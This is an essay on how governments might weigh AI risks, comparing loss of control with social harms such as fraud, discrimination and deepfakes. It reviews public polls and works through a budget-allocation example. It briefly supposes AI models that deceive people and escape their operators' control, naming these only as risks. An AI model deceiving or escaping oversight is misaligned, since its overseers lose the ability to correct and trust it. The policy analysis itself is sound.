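Two ministers can agree on every fact about AI and still rank its risks differently because they use different standards. One might ask which danger could kill the most people, and the other which danger is already hurting someone. Six standards come up repeatedly in this debate, most of them from older arguments about health, poverty and the environment.

### How bad a harm is, and whether anyone can undo it

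One way to rank risks is by expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A disaster that would kill 10 million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, so it ranks above a problem that reliably kills 500 people a year. Shulman and Thornley apply a version of this standard when they ask governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis on catastrophes. On most published forecasts, loss of control ranks first, because even a small chance of everyone dying outweighs a great deal of fraud. But this ranking depends on a probability nobody can check. If the yearly chance of the first disaster were 1 in 10 million instead, it would amount to one expected death a year and rank far below the problem that kills 500.

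Ranking risks by irreversibility puts harms that people can never undo ahead of equally large harms that they can repair. The philosopher Toby Ord defends this approach in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that nobody can learn from an extinction. Permanent loss of control of AI ranks at the top almost by definition. A wrongly stopped welfare payment ranks low, because the government can pay the money back.

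But some social harms are irreversible too. Nobody can bring back a user who has died by suicide, or recall an abusive image that thousands of strangers have copied. Precaution can also do permanent damage, because patients could die waiting for a cure that slower AI development had delayed. Cass Sunstein has long made this objection to precautionary rules in general, arguing that there are risks on every side. It is a serious objection to a moratorium on AI, but a much weaker one to a testing body that delays a release by days, if at all.

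### What a tester can change, and what others leave undone

Tractability is how much harm an extra pound of spending would prevent. The Copenhagen Consensus, a project built on this idea by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, asks economists to rank responses to the world's problems by what extra spending would achieve. By this standard, an institute should favour work that leads to quick fixes, such as finding gaps in safeguards against misuse or finding chatbot replies that make unhappy users worse off. Loss of control ranks lower, since a developer told that its model deceives people may not know how to make it honest.

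Ranking risks by tractability favors problems that people already know how to work on. A new problem looks intractable until someone has funded research on it. The UK institute described its risk models for loss of control as far less developed than those for cyberattacks, which a minister could have taken as a reason to spend either less or more on the subject.

An extra researcher usually achieves more in a neglected field, because nobody has made the easy discoveries yet. The philosopher William MacAskill made neglect one of his tests for choosing a cause in *Doing Good Better* (2015). That test clearly favoured loss of control in 2023, when police forces, banks and equality regulators already worked on fraud and discrimination, but hardly anyone in government worked on AI systems that escape their operators' control. The case is a little weaker now that private evaluators work inside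 the leading companies.

It is hard to tell whether other people are actually doing the work. A regulator may have a legal duty to prevent discrimination by software but no staff who can examine a language model. An official who relies on the organisation chart will think the problem is covered and leave it alone.

### Fairness to people already harmed

On this view, a government owes more to people AI has already harmed than to people it might harm later, especially if those already harmed had little power to begin with. Gebru and her colleagues made a similar argument in their response to the pause letter. Octavia Field Reid of the Ada Lovelace Institute has warned of a backlash from "minoritised groups and those most affected by AI harms", according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*.

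She was commenting on a November 2024 survey described in NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* According to DIGIT, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the general population. A government that looked only at the national figure would miss this difference.

One reason to put discrimination, sexual deepfakes and injuries from chatbots first is fairness to the people already harmed. But future victims have claims too, and cannot yet complain to anyone. A harder objection for an institute is that people who have already suffered need compensation, or an official who will reverse a decision, and testing upcoming models provides neither.

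### Democratic mandate and the polls

A government could start with the risks that worry its citizens most, since they pay for the work and live with the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses this standard when it argues that British ministers' move away from regulation is out of step with public opinion, in a survey covered by CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Hersey's (2025) *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* reports that the survey came out in December 2025, a day after the technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future.

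It is harder to say which risks the public would put first. In Britain, ONS (2026) reports an official survey, and *UK Compass* describes research by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, which also tested political messages about AI on voters. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the summer of 2026, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll from a week later by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

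| Poll | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 3,510 adults in Great Britain, 3–28 June 2026 | How could AI negatively affect your life? (several answers allowed) | Harder to spot fake news 81%; personal data used without consent 77%; cybercrime 63% |
| *UK Compass* | 2,911 UK adults, December 2025 | How concerned are you about each of 14 risks? | "Extremely": deepfakes 51%; privacy, children's safety and nuclear risk a third or more each |
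| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adults, 16 June–19 July 2026 | What impact will AI have on each area over ten years? | Negative: privacy 69%; children's safety online 61%; jobs 58%; accuracy of online news 51% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%; somewhat 35% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so? | People 52%; agents 33% |
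| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | How important should each goal be in the government's approach to AI? | Extremely or very important: human control and protecting workers, about 80% each |

The two Quinnipiac results show how much the wording of a question matters. Nearly three quarters of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only a third were more worried about AI agents than about people misusing AI. The first question was only whether future systems "could potentially" be a threat, and respondents could be concerned about other risks as well. In the second, they had to choose between two risks. Campaigners for research on loss of control and campaigners for work on misuse could therefore both cite the same poll. Most published figures on loss of control come from questions that don't require a choice. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults,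 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Respondents to AP-NORC's question could give top priority to both human control and jobs.

The ONS asked people about their own lives, which steers them towards stolen data and fake news and away from risks to humanity as a whole. Its bulletin gives no figure for loss of control, but that does not mean the British are unconcerned about it. Only 4% of the same respondents would trust AI to make decisions in government.

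Questions about work have the same problem. Among people aged 30 to 49, 49% told ONS that AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4% of those over 70, most of whom do not have a job. When *UK Compass* asked about the country instead, 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the Annenberg surveys, 58% of Americans expected AI to be bad for employment, but only 29% had said a few months earlier that they were worried about losing their own job or hours.

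The options a poll offers also affect which risks rank first. *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), a blog post, reports a JL Partners poll of over 3,000 Americans between December 2025 and February 2026. Fraud using AI was the most common worry, with 37% putting it in their top three, while 18% chose political bias. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic ran in late 2025, the most common fear was job loss, at 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking at 56% and misinformation at 52%, according to Coinlive. The two pollsters seem to have offered different choices and counted the answers differently, which probably explains the different results better than a change in opinion that winter. Both results reached the public through second-hand reports.

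Discrimination is the hardest risk to rank. Annenberg asked about 13 areas in its two 2026 surveys, but not about discrimination or loss of control. The closest evidence comes from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which found that 76% of Americans in August 2026 thought employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants. That suggests people care how employers use AI to evaluate them, but it doesn't show whether they would rank discrimination above fraud. Even a good ranking of public concerns would be a flawed standard, because most voters can safely ignore a harm that falls on a small minority.

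The answers on government action are much more consistent. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI developers to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Annenberg found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 89% of British respondents supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, and *UK AI Compass* reports that 78% want the AI Security Institute "or similar" to have real powers.

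Wording affects the size of these majorities. *UK Compass* found 85% in favour of stronger laws to make AI "safe and secure" rather than voluntary industry guidelines, but few people would say they wanted AI to be unsafe. When Rutgers gave a reason for each side, a clear majority of Americans (59%) still chose strict regulation because of the risks, while 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation.

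The institutes are public laboratories that test models but cannot act on the results, and none of these questions describes them that way. People seem to want something stronger. They may also want it to be independent of ministers, since 80% of respondents in *UK Compass* distrusted the British government's ability to control AI. Company leaders are also distrusted, with 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll having little or no trust in them.

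### Why the top priority should not get the whole budget

Even if a government decides, by whatever standard, that loss of control matters most, it does not follow that all the money should go there. Suppose that, from a budget of 100, spending x on loss of control prevents 10√x units of harm and spending y on social harms prevents 5√y. Work on loss of control then prevents twice as much harm as the same spending on social harms. But because returns diminish, spending 80 on loss of control and 20 on social harms prevents about 112 units, while spending all 100 on loss of control prevents only 100.

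| Spent on loss of control | Spent on social harms | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | About 112 |
| 50 | 50 | About 106 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |

The best split is 80 and 20. Even an equal split is better than giving everything to the more important risk.

This happens because each programme has diminishing returns. A team runs its most informative tests first, and the hundredth researcher adds less than the tenth. In the example, the last unit of money spent on loss of control prevents about 0.5 units of harm, while the first unit spent on social harms prevents 5. Moving money from loss of control to social harms therefore helps until one more unit would do equal good in either programme, which happens when loss of control gets 80 units and social harms gets 20.

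The best split in the example can still give some harms very little. If work on loss of control prevented 100√x instead of 10√x, social harms would get only about a quarter of a unit out of 100. Someone who takes the higher forecasts of extinction seriously, and thinks testing can do much to reduce the risk, has a consistent reason to spend almost everything on loss of control.

Some work also achieves nothing below a minimum size. A trial of how chatbots affect people over a month, for example, needs enough participants to detect an effect. If the programme on social harms needed a budget of at least 40, the government should still pay for it, because a split of 60 and 40 prevents about 109 units. If it needed more than 64, the government would do better to drop it. If a small country had only 20 to spend and useful work on loss of control started at 30, it should spend everything on social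 harms and leave loss of control to larger partners.

Now suppose the estimates are very uncertain, and work on loss of control might prevent 20√x units of harm or nothing at all, with equal odds. The average is still 10√x, so 80 and 20 is still the best split for a government that cares only about the average. But it is now valuable to find out which is true. A government that knew in advance would put everything into social harms if work on loss of control prevented nothing, and about 94% into loss of control otherwise. It would prevent about 128 units on average instead of 112. It could spend up to 23 of its 100 on a study that settled the question and still prevent more harm on average than it would without the study. No real study would settle it, but a partial answer would still be useful, as would a budget that ministers can revise every year.

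Caution could lead a minister to move money in either direction. A minister who fears wasting it will shift it to social harms, where results are easier to see, while one who fears the worst outcome will shift it to loss of control.

### One institute's agenda and a whole government's

A risk can come first for an AI institute and well down the list for the government as a whole. A fire brigade spends nothing on cancer, but this doesn't mean the state thinks fires are worse. When ONS asked about the most important issues facing the country, 88% of respondents named the cost of living, but that is no reason for AI testers to study it.

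The six standards apply at different levels. Expected harm, irreversibility, fairness and democratic mandate are mainly questions for the whole government, because they concern what the state should protect people from. Tractability and neglect depend on which body is doing the work. If voters are most afraid of fraud, ministers have a reason to fund police and bank regulators, but a much weaker reason to reassign the institute's hacking experts to fraud work.

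In 2024, the UK institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that it focused particularly on "the gravest of risks", although its tests also covered effects on society. That is a sensible agenda for a specialist body, provided that some other part of government deals with the other risks.

### Dividing the work

The obvious division of work is for the institute to handle extreme risks and for existing regulators to handle social harms. Britain has moved in this direction since 2025, when ministers removed bias from the institute's focus. This division suits each side's strengths, since the institute has early access to models and the regulators have legal powers.

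Some harms don't fit neatly under either the institute or a regulator. Emotional reliance on chatbots needs the institute's tests and a regulator's powers. Political persuasion is harder to assign because it has no obvious regulator. Britain's Electoral Commission oversees campaign spending but has no general power over the truth of what campaigners claim, let alone over what a chatbot tells a voter in private. A strict division of labour would leave nobody responsible for political persuasion, even though the institute has done some of the best research on it.

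The main objection is that governments tend to carry out only the first half of the plan. They fund the institute, announce that others will handle social harms, and then give those others no money or new powers. Recent British policy fits this pattern fairly well. Ministers put off a general AI law, and Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* argues that they have concentrated on helping businesses adopt AI, partly through "sandboxes" that exempt companies from some regulations while they test new products. It adds that public bodies using AI keep asking whether what they are doing is legal and ethical. These bodies would have to prevent unfair decisions under the proposed division.

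The institute's half is also incomplete. In 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they thought would give it the power and independence it needed. Two years later it still depended on companies' consent, but it at least has a budget and staff for the work.

In the budget example, if the institute spends 80 on loss of control and the regulators never receive the other 20, the government prevents about 89 units of harm, less than the 100 it would have prevented by giving everything to the institute. If the regulators receive even 5 of the promised 20, the total rises slightly above 100 and the division is worthwhile. A small budget for social harms that is actually paid is therefore much better than a large one that is only promised, as long as the regulators also have the legal power to obtain the records they need.

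A minister who takes a social harm off the institute's agenda should be able to say which body is now responsible for it, how much that body spends on it and what it can order a company to do. Until British ministers can say this about discrimination, the institute should keep a small team on social harms. The team could at least run the cheap tests, such as swapping names on résumés, and pass the results to whichever regulator can use them.
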